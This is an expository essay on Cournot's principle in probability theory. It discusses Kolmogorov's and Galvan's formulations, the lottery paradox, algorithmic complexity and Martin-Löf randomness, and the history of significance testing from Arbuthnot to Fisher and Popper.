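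The Swedish statistician Harald Cramér repeated both principles in his 1946 textbook, *Mathematical Methods of Statistics*. He called Principle A the "frequency interpretation" of probability. He stated Principle B for events with a very small or zero probability and called it a "particular case" of the frequency interpretation. Shafer and Vovk point out that Principle B isn't strictly a particular case of it.

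The weak form of Cournot's principle is a special case of Principle A, because an event with a very small probability will have a very small frequency in a long series of trials. But Principle B is the strong form, which Principle A doesn't include because it doesn't cover one particular trial.

Cramér's mistake is understandable, because the principles are closely related, but Principle A depends on Principle B rather than the reverse. Principle A is itself a prediction about a single thing, one long series, and it follows from Principle B given the three assumptions above.

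Cramér's book was influential, but his readers seem to have taken little interest in this part of it. In 2003, Shafer and Vovk knew of no other textbook or philosophical discussion that imitated or examined Kolmogorov's formulation. A textbook by Boris Gnedenko, a student of Kolmogorov's, makes probability depend on a set of conditions, as the *Grundbegriffe* does, but leaves out the two principles. The American probabilist Joseph Doob, who did much to make Kolmogorov's axioms usable, thought the meaning of a probability was a matter for people who use probabilities in practice.

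### An event of probability zero that happens

Kolmogorov's Remark II is more puzzling. It begins with the familiar point that an impossible event has probability 0, but an event with probability 0 need not be impossible. Kolmogorov then adds that if P(A) = 0, Principle B implies that A will not happen on a single trial, but A may still happen in a long enough series. By Principle A, its frequency will be very small, and "might, for example, be equal to 1/n".

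This conflicts with the way probabilists now think. Let Aᵢ be the event that A happens on trial i, and suppose that each Aᵢ has probability 0. Then

P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) = 0.

This follows from Axioms I to V alone, whether or not the trials are independent. If Principle B applies to the whole series, we can be practically certain that A will not happen even once, however large n is.

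We could avoid the conflict by reading "probability 0" as "probability too small to matter", but many such probabilities can add up to one that does matter. Borel and his French colleagues thought of zero as an idealisation of very small numbers, but Vovk doubts that someone as rigorous as Kolmogorov would have.

Vovk's own solution depends on not fixing the number of trials in advance. Kolmogorov required conditions that can be repeated without limit. No fixed number of trials can settle whether A will ever happen, so the inequality above does not apply to the event that it does. Vovk proves that some measures satisfy Axioms I to V and give A probability 0 on every trial but probability 1 of happening at some point. Axiom VI rules out such measures, because it implies that the probability that A ever happens is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. So Remark II is compatible with the axioms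 Kolmogorov had stated by then, but not with the one he added in the next chapter.

One of Vovk's measures corresponds to drawing a waiting time "uniformly" from all the whole numbers. Suppose someone draws a number T from 1, 2, 3, …, and A happens on trial T and on no other. The probability that T belongs to a given set is the limit, as n grows, of the set's share of the first n numbers. Even numbers have probability ½ and multiples of ten have probability 1/10. Then:

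- **A has probability 0 on every trial.** A single number makes up a share of 1/n of the first n numbers, and this goes to 0.
- **A has probability 0 of happening in any series whose length we fix beforehand.** The numbers from 1 to a million, for example, also make up a share that goes to 0.
- **A happens eventually with probability 1.** T is certain to be some whole number.

When A happens, it has happened once in T trials. Its frequency at that moment is 1/T, which is Kolmogorov's "1/n".

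Countable additivity rules out this example because exactly one of the events T = 1, T = 2, T = 3 and so on must happen, but their probabilities add up to 0 instead of 1. The example also shows why frequencies can't establish countable additivity. Suppose we could draw T a thousand times and got a thousand different numbers. Each of them would have a frequency of 1/1000, and every other number would have a frequency of 0. All these frequencies are close to 0, the probability of each number, as Principle A requires, even though the frequencies add up to 1 and the probabilities add up to 0.

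The description of T so far is incomplete, because some sets have no limiting share. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 11 of the first 99 numbers and 111 of the first 199, and their share keeps swinging between about 0.11 and 0.56. Vovk assigns probabilities to such sets with a generalised limit, which depends on a free ultrafilter. A free ultrafilter is a consistent way of classing every set of whole numbers as either big or small, with all finite sets small. The axiom of choice implies that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can construct one, so nobody could write down the whole measure.

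Vovk's example does not rely on any unusual dependence between trials. For any number of trials fixed in advance, the measure agrees exactly with a model in which A never happens. All the probabilities are therefore 0 or 1, so the trials satisfy the definition of independence.

The result shows that Remark II is consistent, but it is hard to see how the remark could describe anything people observe. We can always set an upper limit on the length of a real series in advance. One trial per second for a trillion years makes about 3 × 10¹⁹ trials. So before starting we can name the event "A happens within the first 10²⁰ trials", which has probability 0. If anyone ever sees A happen, this event has happened too, and by Principle B we should give up the measure. Kolmogorov may have had doubts himself. Vovk notes that the 1974 Russian edition lacks the emphatic phrase "by no means" and the example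 of a frequency of 1/n, both of which were in the 1933 version of the remark.

### Galvan's single criterion

If we have to apply Principle B to long series anyway, we could write that requirement into Principle B and drop Principle A. Galvan does so in his work on Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability. Under the classical definition, the list of equally likely cases determined an event's probability, and Cournot's principle then gave a prediction. In the modern theory, many measures satisfy the axioms, so we first have to ask which one applies to a given experiment.

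*Nonprobabilistic typicality with application to quantum mechanics* (2022) uses Kolmogorov's Principle B as a criterion for deciding which probability measure, if any, belongs to an experiment. A measure belongs to an experiment if the events to which it gives a probability close to 1 are practically certain. If no measure meets this criterion, the experiment has no probabilities. One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't need the "certain conditions" that Kolmogorov mentioned but did not discuss.

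For one toss of a coin, this criterion is too weak. Whether heads has probability 0.5 or 0.6, the only event with probability close to 1 is "heads or tails", so both measures meet the criterion whatever the coin is like. Kolmogorov could use Principle A to distinguish between them. Galvan instead extends the criterion to every number of repetitions. A measure P *governs* an experiment if there is a number δ below 1 such that, for every n, each event with probability at least δ under the product measure Pⁿ is practically certain in n repetitions.

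The events that are typical under Pⁿ must be practically certain. The definition requires only that δ be less than 1, but in practice δ has to be very close to 1. If δ were 0.9, an event with probability 0.9 would count as practically certain, although it fails to happen in about one trial out of ten.

Galvan proves that at most one measure can govern an experiment. The proof needs only one rule about practical certainty, which is that two events that exclude each other can't both be practically certain. Suppose that two measures govern the same coin, one with P(heads) = 0.5 and the other with P(heads) = 0.6, and that δ is 0.999 for both. Consider 100,000 tosses and these two events:

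- F: the frequency of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- G: the frequency of heads is between 0.55 and 0.65.

The two frequency ranges leave out their endpoints, so F and G can't both happen. By Chebyshev's inequality, F has a probability of at least 0.999 under the first product measure, and G has a probability of at least 0.999 under the second. If both measures governed the coin, F and G would both be practically certain. Since they can't both happen, at most one of the measures governs the coin.

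The general proof is the same. If two measures give different probabilities to some event, we choose two ranges that do not overlap, one around each probability. By Bernoulli's theorem, as n grows, the probability that the frequency lies in the first range approaches 1 under the first measure, and the probability that it lies in the second range approaches 1 under the second measure. Some n is therefore large enough, however close to 1 the two values of δ are.

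The theorem depends on the words "for every n". If we imposed the condition only for series of up to 10,000 tosses, the proof could not distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.501, because the frequency in such a series typically varies by about 0.005 in either direction. But the full condition is too strong for real coins, because it covers series of 10³⁰ tosses, and any coin would wear away long before then. Galvan acknowledges that the condition is an idealisation, mainly because it requires perfect independence for any number of trials. For a real coin, we can at best hope for a measure that meets the criterion up to some large number of tosses, and several slightly different measures may do so.

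The theorem also does not show that any measure governs a given experiment. Galvan leaves this open, which fits Kolmogorov's view that the existence of a probability is a hypothesis. Galvan also leaves open whether the same measure could govern two experiments that we can tell apart by observation. If it could, a list of the practically certain events would not include everything we can learn about an experiment from experience.

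### Is the criterion circular?

Galvan calls a selected event practically certain if its frequency in a long sequence of trials is very close to 1. This seems open to a charge of circularity, because Cournot's principle was supposed to explain why frequencies agree with probabilities, and this definition makes a frequency part of the principle. In an earlier paper, Galvan himself had warned against defining practical certainty as a particular rate of exceptions.

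The charge is only partly right. The later definition assumes a connection between probability and frequency only for events with probabilities close to 1, and it does not specify a rate of exceptions. It therefore does not assume that an event with probability 0.5 will have a frequency close to 0.5. We derive the frequency of heads from the product measure and Bernoulli's theorem. The assumption is much weaker than the conclusion appears to be, although the two support each other, as Castelnuovo found with the weak form and his empirical law of chance. A measure can also fail the test. If someone proposes 0.6 for a fair coin, we can repeat the series of 100,000 tosses many times and find that event G, which should be practically certain under that measure, hardly ever happens.

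A more serious difficulty is that the test can go wrong. Even an event with probability ½ could happen on nearly every trial of a long sequence, and we would then wrongly call it practically certain. Galvan accepts that the procedure "may sometimes produce the wrong result", and replies that this is true of any measurement. But to rely on a particular test, we have to assume that it isn't one of the misleading ones, and that assumption is again the strong form of Cournot's principle.

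The same problem arises when we use the result. Galvan says that a practically certain event will almost certainly happen on a single trial, and calls this a "natural consequence" of the definition. But this inference is the step from the weak form to the strong form that Cramér overlooked.

The uniqueness theorem does not depend on this definition. Its proof uses only Galvan's postulate that two mutually exclusive events can't both be practically certain. We could therefore leave practical certainty undefined, as Kolmogorov did, and keep the criterion and the theorem without circularity, but we would then need another way to decide which events are practically certain.

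## The lottery: which improbable events can be ruled out

A high probability is not enough to make an event practically certain. Suppose officials draw five different numbers from 1 to 90. If we ignore the order, there are 43,949,268 possible combinations. In a fair draw each has a probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, far below the 10⁻⁶ that Borel considered negligible on the human scale. So whichever combination we name, it seems practically certain that the officials will not draw it, even though they are going to draw one of them.

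This is the usual objection to Cournot's principle. The harshest critics Shafer quotes are the statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy, easy to swallow in the absence of rigorous thinking". They wonder whether Borel, Lévy, Markov and Kolmogorov repeated it partly to dismiss questions about what probability means.

*Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) formulates a literal version of Cournot's principle, in which no event with a probability below some fixed ε > 0 ever occurs. This version would rule out every complete history of a long enough trial, because each has a probability below ε. With Borel's cosmic threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰, 167 tosses of a fair coin are enough.

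Lévy and Kolmogorov did not take the principle literally. Lévy said that we can't neglect all the unlikely cases together, and Kolmogorov made a similar point about practical certainties in his Remark I. They can be criticized, though, for writing very little about which improbable events the principle covers.

### Three premises that clash

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the lottery as a paradox about rational belief in 1959 and published it in 1961. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, quotes his later version, which has a million tickets and one prize. The paradox arises from three premises, which Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, calls the Lockean Thesis, the Conjunction Principle and the No Contradictions Principle:

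- **Lockean Thesis.** It is rational to believe a statement if, and only if, it is rational to give it a probability above some threshold slightly below 1.
- **Conjunction Principle.** If it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe that both are true.
- **No Contradictions Principle.** It is never rational to believe a contradiction.

Each ticket has probability 0.999999 of losing, so by the first premise we should believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. By repeated use of the second premise, we should believe that every ticket will lose. But we also know that one ticket will win, and together these beliefs contradict the third premise.

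Cournot's principle resembles the first premise of the lottery paradox, that we may believe whatever is highly probable, but it concerns predictions instead of beliefs. One reply to the paradox is to drop this premise and believe only what is certain. Kyburg answered that we would then have almost no beliefs about the world. We would also lose every prediction about a long series of coin tosses.

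Another reply is to believe what is highly probable unless a further condition, stated in terms of probability and logic, excludes it. Douven and Williamson (2006) argue in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* that a broad class of such proposals reduces to the trivial claim that a probability of 1 is enough for belief.

In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, more than 99.9999% of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences have between 400 and 600 heads. Many other sets contain just as many sequences, and every sequence is left out of at least one of them. A rule that uses only the probabilities and the logical relations between events gives no reason to choose one of these sets over another, so we would have to predict all of them or none. Predicting all of them would rule out every possible sequence. So to predict between 400 and 600 heads, and not the other events of equal probability, we need a reason that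 doesn't come from the probability measure.

### Why the paradox appeared so late

Shafer asks why nobody treated the lottery as a problem for Cournot's principle before about 1960, even though the example was familiar. The French government once ran a lottery in which players could bet on all five numbers drawn from 90, and it ignored the possibility that anyone would guess them.

One of Shafer's explanations is that earlier authors worked out the probabilities they needed for a particular problem one at a time, instead of beginning with a probability measure. The modern theory starts with a measure that gives every event a probability at once, so all the combinations are improbable before anyone asks about any of them. Shafer also suggests that earlier authors understood certainty differently, as something that involves a person as well as an object.

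The first explanation seems better, because it accounts for why the number of improbable events became so conspicuous. But some earlier authors noticed the problem. According to Makinson, John Venn partly anticipated it in his book of 1876. Venn considered many alternatives, each very improbable, exactly one of which must be true. He concluded that we should disbelieve every one of them while admitting that one is true. In 1929 Frank Ramsey wrote that we can be nearly certain of each of many statements and also nearly certain that one of them is false.

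### Naming a ticket in advance

Prespecification removes the paradox for one person with one ticket. Someone who names the combination 7, 19, 33, 58, 84 before the draw may predict that the officials will not draw it. The same person can name several combinations and treat the list as one event. A list of 43 combinations has a probability of about 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, below Borel's human threshold, but the probability for a list of 44 is just above it. The list of all combinations has probability 1, so the principle does not rule it out.

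The reply works less well when the predictions come from different people. Suppose 43,949,268 people each name a different combination. Each has singled out one improbable event in advance and may use the strong form of the principle to conclude that it will not happen, yet one of them will be wrong. A bystander who has heard all the predictions knows that someone will be wrong, but not who.

So whether we may rule out an event depends on which other events we are also ruling out. This is reasonable for a rule about making predictions, but it would be very strange for a law of nature, since what people write down does not affect how the numbered balls move. Cournot's phrase "physically impossible" suggests a law of nature, but the lottery is a good reason to read his principle as a rule about making predictions.

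### How many predictions can we make at once?

We can bound the probability that at least one prediction in a set is wrong. Suppose each of m predictions has probability ε of being wrong. The probability that the first or the second is wrong is the sum of their probabilities of error minus the probability that both are wrong, so it is at most 2ε. If we add the other predictions one at a time in the same way, the probability of at least one error is at most mε, whether or not the predictions are independent.

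For ε = 0.001 the numbers are:

| Number of predictions, m | Upper bound, mε | Probability of an error if the predictions are independent | Probability of an error if no two can fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00996 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.632 | 1 |

If each prediction has a 0.001 probability of error, the probability of at least one error in ten predictions is at most 0.01, so ten are almost as safe as one. For a thousand predictions, this upper bound is 1, which is uninformative, and the true probability depends on how the predictions are related. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, if we predict of each ticket that it will lose, exactly one prediction will be wrong. If all the predictions fail in the same circumstances, the probability of any error is still only 0.001. To guarantee that this probability is below 0.001 without knowing how a thousand predictions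 are related, we would need each to have an error probability below 10⁻⁶. Statisticians use similar arithmetic when they carry out many tests at once.

Kyburg's solution was to give up the Conjunction Principle. He called the insistence on using it in every context "conjunctivitis". Makinson proposes to keep it as a "lossy" rule, by analogy with image compression. Each use loses a little certainty, but never more than the combined uncertainty of the statements we started with. We can therefore use the rule a few times if we start with statements well above our threshold.

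This seems better than giving up the rule altogether. A physicist who predicts the outcomes of two experiments needs to be able to combine the predictions, and the bound limits how much doing so can raise the probability of error. The bound also explains why the paradox is convincing with a million tickets but not with a dozen, where each ticket's chance of winning is too large to ignore.

Makinson had noticed a related puzzle as a graduate student in 1964. A textbook writer believed every statement in the book, but wrote in the preface that some errors must remain. If the book contains 1,000 independent statements, each with probability 0.999 of being true, the writer is right to think an error more likely than not. Makinson concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs that can't all be true, at least when there are many of them and finding the mistake would take a lot of work.

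The arithmetic limits the number of predictions but does not determine which ones to make.

### A chosen few

Shafer would replace practical certainty with prediction. He calls every probability a forecast. A forecast can be quite loose, because nobody who forecasts an inch of rain expects exactly an inch. A prediction is a definite statement that something will happen. Shafer recommends singling out a few high probabilities as predictions and leaving the rest as forecasts. We have to make predictions in advance and have limited time, so the predictions have to be simple. "We cannot make 5 billion predictions", he writes. (If the order of the five numbers matters, the draw has 5,273,912,160 possible outcomes.)

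One advantage of this proposal is that a prediction is something a person does, so it is no longer strange that other predictions affect whether we should make it. But lack of time is a weak restriction, because a computer can quickly list every combination. The proposal therefore relies mostly on the requirement that predictions be simple.

An older way to measure simplicity uses the length of a description. Shafer uses betting strategies instead. In his more recent "disciplined" version of the principle, a prediction also needs support from similar tests that the source of the probabilities has passed.

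### Descriptions as computer programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a way to measure complexity by the length of a program. Given a fixed programming language in which every program is a string of zeros and ones, the complexity of a string s, written C(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s.

In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, 1,000 heads and a typical irregular sequence have the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻³⁰². A program can print the first with an instruction to repeat "heads" 1,000 times, which takes only a few bits in a convenient language. The shortest program for the second usually has to include the whole sequence, which takes about 1,000 bits.

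Most sequences resemble the second one. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits, and each prints at most one sequence, so fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences have a complexity below 900. The probability that a fair coin produces one of them is less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

In *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, Shen uses complexity to explain how data can count against a model. He imagines a factory that inspects the well-shuffled packs of cards it sells. All orders of the cards are equally probable, so it is not obvious how the inspectors could reject any pack. He answers that an event discredits a model if it is both very improbable and simple. A thousand tails in a row from a fair coin meets both conditions. "The first toss is a tail" is simple, but its probability is ½. A specific irregular sequence of a thousand tosses is as improbable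 as a thousand tails, but it does not discredit the model because it is not simple.

Shen thinks that an event's simplicity matters for testing a model but not for applying it. We usually ignore an accident that is less likely than being killed by a meteorite, without first checking that it has a short description. This is sensible for a single danger, but the lottery shows that we can't ignore all such events together, so the number of events matters both for testing a model and for applying it. Shen adds that events that interest us probably have simple descriptions anyway.

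### Collecting the simple events

Suppose a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses looks irregular, and then someone points out that every third toss alternates between heads and tails. There are 333 such tosses, so for a fair coin the probability of this pattern is 2⁻³³². Shen says that we would probably stop believing the coin is fair, even though nobody had thought of the pattern beforehand, because it is so simple that someone could have.

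He justifies this by combining all the simple improbable events into one. For example, take every event with a description shorter than 100 bits and a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰⁰. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ such descriptions, so by the bound mε, the probability that at least one of these events happens is less than 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. We can specify this combined event before the experiment, and Shen remarks that his own paper does so.

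This is the best answer to the lottery paradox for long series of tosses. Every individual sequence is improbable, but nearly all are too complex to be on the list, so we can rule out everything on the list together. The answer does not depend on who made the predictions or how much time they had.

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf gave the idea a general form in 1966. A Martin-Löf test is a series of events U₁, U₂, U₃, …, each contained in the one before. Each Uₖ must have probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, and there must be an algorithm that eventually confirms that a sequence belongs to Uₖ whenever it does.

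The sequences that Ville used against von Mises provide an example. Let Uₖ be the event that heads never fall behind tails in the first 4ᵏ tosses of a fair coin. Its probability is below 2⁻ᵏ, and anyone can check it by counting. If heads have not fallen behind after 4¹⁰ (about a million) tosses, the sequence belongs to U₁₀, whose probability is below 1/1000. An endless sequence in which heads never fall behind belongs to every Uₖ, so it fails the test at every level.

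An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test in this way. There are infinitely many tests, but only countably many, because each requires an algorithm. Martin-Löf showed that we can combine them:

1. Number the tests 1, 2, 3, and so on.
2. Form a new event Vₖ by taking the event at level k + 1 from the first test, the event at level k + 2 from the second, the event at level k + 3 from the third, and so on. A sequence belongs to Vₖ if it belongs to any of these.
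3. Add the probabilities. The total is at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺³⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵏ.

The events V₁, V₂, V₃, … therefore form a test themselves, and a sequence that fails any of the original tests also fails this universal one. For a given level, we need to apply Cournot's principle only once, to a single event that covers every pattern an algorithm can detect. But a pattern detected by the hundredth test must be 2¹⁰⁰ times as improbable to count as strongly as it would in that test alone.

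Martin-Löf's tests also apply to finite series. Vovk describes the tests as a translation of Kolmogorov's definition, under which a member of a finite set is typical if its complexity is as great as possible.

### Two limits on complexity

No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, we could write a short program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

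As a result, we can show that a sequence is simple by finding a short program for it, but we have no general method for showing that it isn't. In practice, people can use ordinary compression software. Shen suggests tossing a coin a million times and compressing the result with gzip. He says that this will never save more than 1%, however often we try, since fewer than one sequence in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ can be compressed that much.

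But software can also miss a very short description. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, which turn a "seed" of perhaps 1,000 bits into billions of bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. (The proof that such generators exist assumes that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, which no one has proved.) The output has low complexity, because a short program can print it from the seed, but someone who doesn't know the seed would have no practical way to discover this.

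The other limit is that complexity depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can contain an interpreter for any other, so changing the language changes any complexity by at most the interpreter's length. Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, point out that this makes complexity objective only up to an unspecified constant. Kolmogorov guessed that for natural programming languages the constant would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Vovk objects that even 100 bits correspond to a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in a probability, which is far too large an error for statistics.

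The choice of language matters less for longer data. A difference of a few hundred bits has little effect on whether a sequence of a million tosses compresses to half its length. But when five numbers are drawn from 90, 26 bits are enough to give every combination its own code. One language could have a very short program for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and another for somebody's family birthdays. Complexity therefore can't determine whether a single draw was suspicious.

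We could avoid this problem by going back to events that someone actually specified in advance. Shen concludes that we can replace one problematic requirement, simplicity, with another, specification before the observation. In practice we can't do without either, because people often notice a pattern only after seeing the data, and they are sometimes right to take it seriously.

### Events that nobody announced

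Gurevich and Passmore look for a version of Cournot's principle that applies in such cases. Their "bridge principle" requires only that the event be specified independently of the trial, so the specification can come afterwards.

One way to do this is for someone to specify the event without knowing the result. If one person draws a card in secret and another, who has had no contact with the first, then names the king of spades, a match is surprising. The other way is for the event to have a simple description. If a coin lands heads 40 times and then tails, we would suspect cheating even though nobody predicted it, because the description is so short that someone could naturally have written it down beforehand.

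They also discuss a similar real case, in which Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey, conducted the drawings for the top line on the ballot. Democrats won 40 of the 41 drawings. If they had an even chance in each, the probability of at least 40 wins was 42/2⁴¹, or about 1 in 52 billion. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure but did not order them, and nobody punished Caputo.

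In another of their examples, Donna buys three tickets in a lottery with more than ten million and wins, and it turns out that her husband John runs the lottery. John uses the lottery paradox as a defence, replying that someone had to win and that a stranger with three tickets would have had the same chance.

Gurevich and Passmore answer that the relevant event is "the winner is a close relative or friend of the organiser", rather than "Donna wins". If the close relatives and friends of John, the organiser, hold 60 of ten million tickets, this event has a probability of 6 in a million. It is also simple, but algorithmic complexity would not show this, because a general programming language contains no information about who is married to whom. They therefore use a small logical language with a name for John and terms for "close relative of John" and "close friend of John", and measure an event's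 complexity by the number of symbols in its shortest definition. Defining this event takes only the two terms joined by "or", whereas the language has no way to single out a particular stranger.

The result depends on keeping the language small. If it had a short name for every ticket holder, every possible winner would be equally suspicious. Gurevich and Passmore want the language to contain only relevant background information, such as the fact that lottery organisers have been known to cheat. They advise choosing the language as if one did not know the outcome.

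Gurevich and Passmore admit that this leaves an "annoying freedom" in choosing the threshold, the language and the event. In one example, a couple suspects a man of stalking them. On ten nights they pick a different restaurant at random from at least 100, and he turns up on five of them. Gurevich and Passmore propose the event that he turns up on at least two nights, which has a probability of about 0.004 if he is there by chance. If the threshold is lower than that, they suggest using at least three nights, which has a probability of about 0.0001. But they choose between these events after learning that he turned up on five nights.

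The freedom to choose the event does little harm in this case. There are at most ten events like "he turns up on at least so many nights", so we can multiply the probability by ten to allow for the choice, and the result, 0.001, is still small. The problem is more serious when nobody can count the alternatives. Donna might have been John's dentist, his former teacher or his neighbour's sister, and people might have found any of these connections suspicious. Gurevich and Passmore think that theorists can't solve this problem and that reducing it will take experience, historical records and agreed standards.

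They also require a definite trial with a known set of outcomes and a stated hypothesis about the probabilities. They reject William Dembski's attempt to use a similar principle to argue that life did not arise by chance, because nobody can say when that "trial" began or ended, or which outcomes were possible.

### A version without a probability model

In *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, Vovk (2026) suggests a principle that requires no hypothesis about the probabilities. It uses the universal measure, which gives each finite object a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the object. Each program must mark its own end, which ensures that the weights sum to at most 1. A sequence of 1,000 heads has a much larger weight than a typical sequence of the same length.

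The "universal Cournot principle" is that we do not expect to observe a prespecified event with a small universal measure when a physical process produces a single outcome. Vovk calls this interpretation of his results "very speculative". He notes that Leonid Levin and Vladimir V'yugin had already used variants of the principle.

His theorems concern objects that are not typical members of any simple finite set. If a set counts as simple when its complexity is at most a tenth of the object's, then such objects with complexity above a have a total weight of about 2⁻ᵃᐟ¹⁰, up to a constant factor. If we accept the universal principle, we should therefore expect any highly complex object that a physical process produces to look like a random choice from some simple set.

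Anyone who accepts the ordinary principle and thinks that some simple computable model is correct has a reason to accept the universal principle too. An event's universal measure is at least its probability under any computable probability measure, divided by a factor that depends on the length of that measure's description. So an event with a very small universal measure is improbable under every simple computable model. Applying the universal principle to every physical process, whether or not a simple model exists, is more speculative.

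It seems to need a further condition. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, writes down the results and puts the sheet in a photocopier. The event that the copy shows this sequence is prespecified and almost certainly has a tiny universal measure, but we fully expect it to happen. We could require, as Gurevich and Passmore do, that the specification be independent of the process. Or we could measure complexity relative to the information already available, as Shen recommends for a series of tosses that repeats an earlier one.

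## Significance tests: rejecting a model when an improbable event happens

Cournot's principle also lets us reject a model when an event specified in advance happens although the model gave it a tiny probability. Statisticians call this a significance test. Shafer points out that people in continental Europe who accepted Cournot's principle needed no further rule to justify such a rejection. Statisticians in Britain came to treat testing as a separate problem from the meaning of probability.

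### Arbuthnot's christenings

John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, published an early test of this kind in 1710. He had the numbers of boys and girls christened in London in each of the 82 years from 1629 to 1710, and boys outnumbered girls in every one. Arbuthnot, in *An Argument for Divine Providence*, supposed that boys and girls are equally likely. The probability that boys lead in a given year is then at most ½ (slightly less, because of possible ties). For 82 independent years it is at most

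(½)⁸² ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁵.

Arbuthnot concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs".

He chose the event after seeing the figures, but it is so simple that this hardly matters. Even if he could have picked any of a trillion equally improbable events, the probability of at least one happening would be at most 2 × 10⁻¹³. Small errors in the data don't matter either. His table gives identical figures for 1707 and 1708, which looks like a copying mistake, but leaving out one of those years only doubles the probability.

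The test rejects the model in which boys and girls are equally likely and the years are independent, but it does not show what should replace that model. In 1712 Jacob Bernoulli's nephew Nicolaus argued about this with the Dutch scholar Willem 's Gravesande, in letters that appear in *Correspondence of N. Bernoulli with W. 's Gravesande Regarding Divine Providence*. Bernoulli averaged the yearly ratios and took the probability of a boy to be 7,237/14,000, or about 0.517. With 14,000 births a year, he calculated odds of at least 303 to 1 that the number of boys in any given year would be within 200 of 7,237, and therefore more than half. On his assumptions, the probability that boys outnumber girls in all 82 years is about 0.997, so Arbuthnot's record is unsurprising if boys have a small, constant advantage.

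'S Gravesande accepted this calculation but thought that it supported Arbuthnot. He wrote that chance is not "discerning enough" to favour one sex as the needs of humanity require, and that an intelligent being must therefore have established the advantage. By "chance" he meant even odds, whereas Bernoulli meant any fixed odds. Bernoulli replied that he had never denied Providence. He agreed that boys were more likely than girls in London, and objected only to Arbuthnot's other claim, that chance would rarely bring the numbers of boys and girls so close together. The theorem in his uncle's book implies that chance would usually bring the numbers that close.

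The christening records from those 82 years don't show whether God, biology or something else favours boys. They don't even show that more boys were born, because parents may have been more willing to christen sons than daughters.

'S Gravesande also calculated the probability that, with 11,429 births a year and boys and girls equally likely, the number of boys would be between 5,745 and 6,128 in all 82 years. The odds against this were a 44-digit number to one. But he had taken both limits from the London record, and any record looks improbable when narrow limits are drawn around it. His odds are therefore weaker evidence than Arbuthnot's, although they are much larger.

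### Either a rare event or a false hypothesis

The British statistician R. A. Fisher, whose 1925 manual taught researchers to use significance tests, wrote that a significant result means either the hypothesis is false or something rare has happened. Suppose that 10,000 tosses of a coin give 5,200 heads. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, the probability that the number of heads differs from 5,000 by at least 200 is about 0.00007. So either this model is wrong, or an event with probability 0.00007 has happened.

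The disjunction is logically true, but we cannot tell from it which alternative to choose. To reject the model, we have to dismiss the possibility that a rare event happened, which is the strong form of Cournot's principle. Reznikov (2019), in *Cournot's Principle Connecting Mathematics and Reality*, says that Fisher based his theory of testing on the principle. The theory does depend logically on the principle, but it is doubtful that Fisher started from it, since Shafer has found no British discussion from before the Second World War of the French and Russian view of the principle.

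The test can only count against a hypothesis. The blog post *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You*, from Bayesian Spectacles, quotes Fisher's 1935 remark that the null hypothesis (the one under test) "is never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". If the coin gives 5,010 heads, both the fair-coin model and a model with probability 0.501 of heads pass the test.

The p-value here is 0.00007, which is the probability under the model of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers reject the model if the p-value is below a threshold. Shafer (2026) shows in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* that the method is much older than its name and that the thresholds used to be far stricter. In the table, the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the probabilities come from the normal approximation.

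| Author | Limit, in standard deviations from the mean | Probability of a result outside the limit if the model is true |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Fourier, 1826 | 4.24 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Jules Gavarret, 1840 | 2.83 | 1 in 214 |
| Cournot, 1843 | 4.06 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Fisher, 1925 | about 2 | 1 in 20 |

Fourier was writing about population statistics, and Gavarret about medical treatments. Both regarded their limits as enough for practical certainty. Fisher's threshold of 1 in 20 hardly seems enough, because an event with that probability is more probable than five heads in a row with a fair coin (1 in 32). A result that just passes the threshold may be a good reason to do another experiment, but Cournot's principle does not justify rejecting a model because of it.

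### Popper's rule

The philosopher Karl Popper encountered the same difficulty in 1934, because he held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Probability statements, such as the claim that a coin is fair, seem to fail this requirement because no finite record of results contradicts them. If we toss a fair coin enough times, we should even expect ten thousand tails in a row.

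Popper argued that we cannot falsify the claim by showing that long runs of tails happen too often, because we can always regard many such runs as a single rare event in an even longer series.

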